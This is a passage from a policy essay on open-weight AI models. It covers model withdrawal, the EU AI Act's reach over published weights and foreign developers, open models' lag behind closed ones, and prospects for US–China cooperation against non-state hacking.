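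Withdrawing a closed model to gain time can easily backfire. The preparation window is useful because defenders have a better model than attackers do. Any defenders who lost access for those 19 days had less time to prepare, while the developers of open models kept working. A withdrawal would make sense if attackers were benefiting more from the model than defenders, or if the model were unsafe to run.

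It also gave Z.ai a sales argument. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), from a small news site, describes how the company presented its new model that week as one no government could switch off. Customers must supply their own computers and take responsibility for security. But if abrupt orders meant to control dangerous systems push businesses towards downloadable models, they will enlarge the market for systems that nobody controls.

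### Published weights and foreign developers in law

The European Union's AI Act covers both. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and a company that publishes its model's weights is still covered. Developers who use a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless their model exceeds the Act's compute threshold or the Commission has designated it as a systemic risk.

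The Commission may order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Any of these would work for a closed model, but recalling a published one would only stop law-abiding European hosts from offering it, leaving every downloaded copy in place. The Act can therefore influence a foreign developer that wants European customers, and Tencent was concerned enough about Europe to exclude it from its licences for a time. The Act has little influence over a developer that doesn't care about the European market, or over anyone who already has the file.

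In August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. But a domestic rule would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the best ones. On 3 December, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open model Ergo at 177 days. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, the best open model would still be three months behind. If Chinese companies stopped, and Ergo is the best of the rest, the lag would almost double. If defenders fix half the remaining weaknesses every three months, the longer lag would nearly halve the damage.

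An agreement with Beijing could therefore achieve more than any publication rule Congress can pass. The two governments have little reason to limit their own hacking, but neither gains when criminals or terrorists do it. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, written by American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019, explores whether their countries could cooperate on that narrower problem. The hard part would be persuading Beijing to give up some of the influence it gains from free Chinese models, and persuading Chinese companies that the agreement wouldn't mainly benefit their American competitors.
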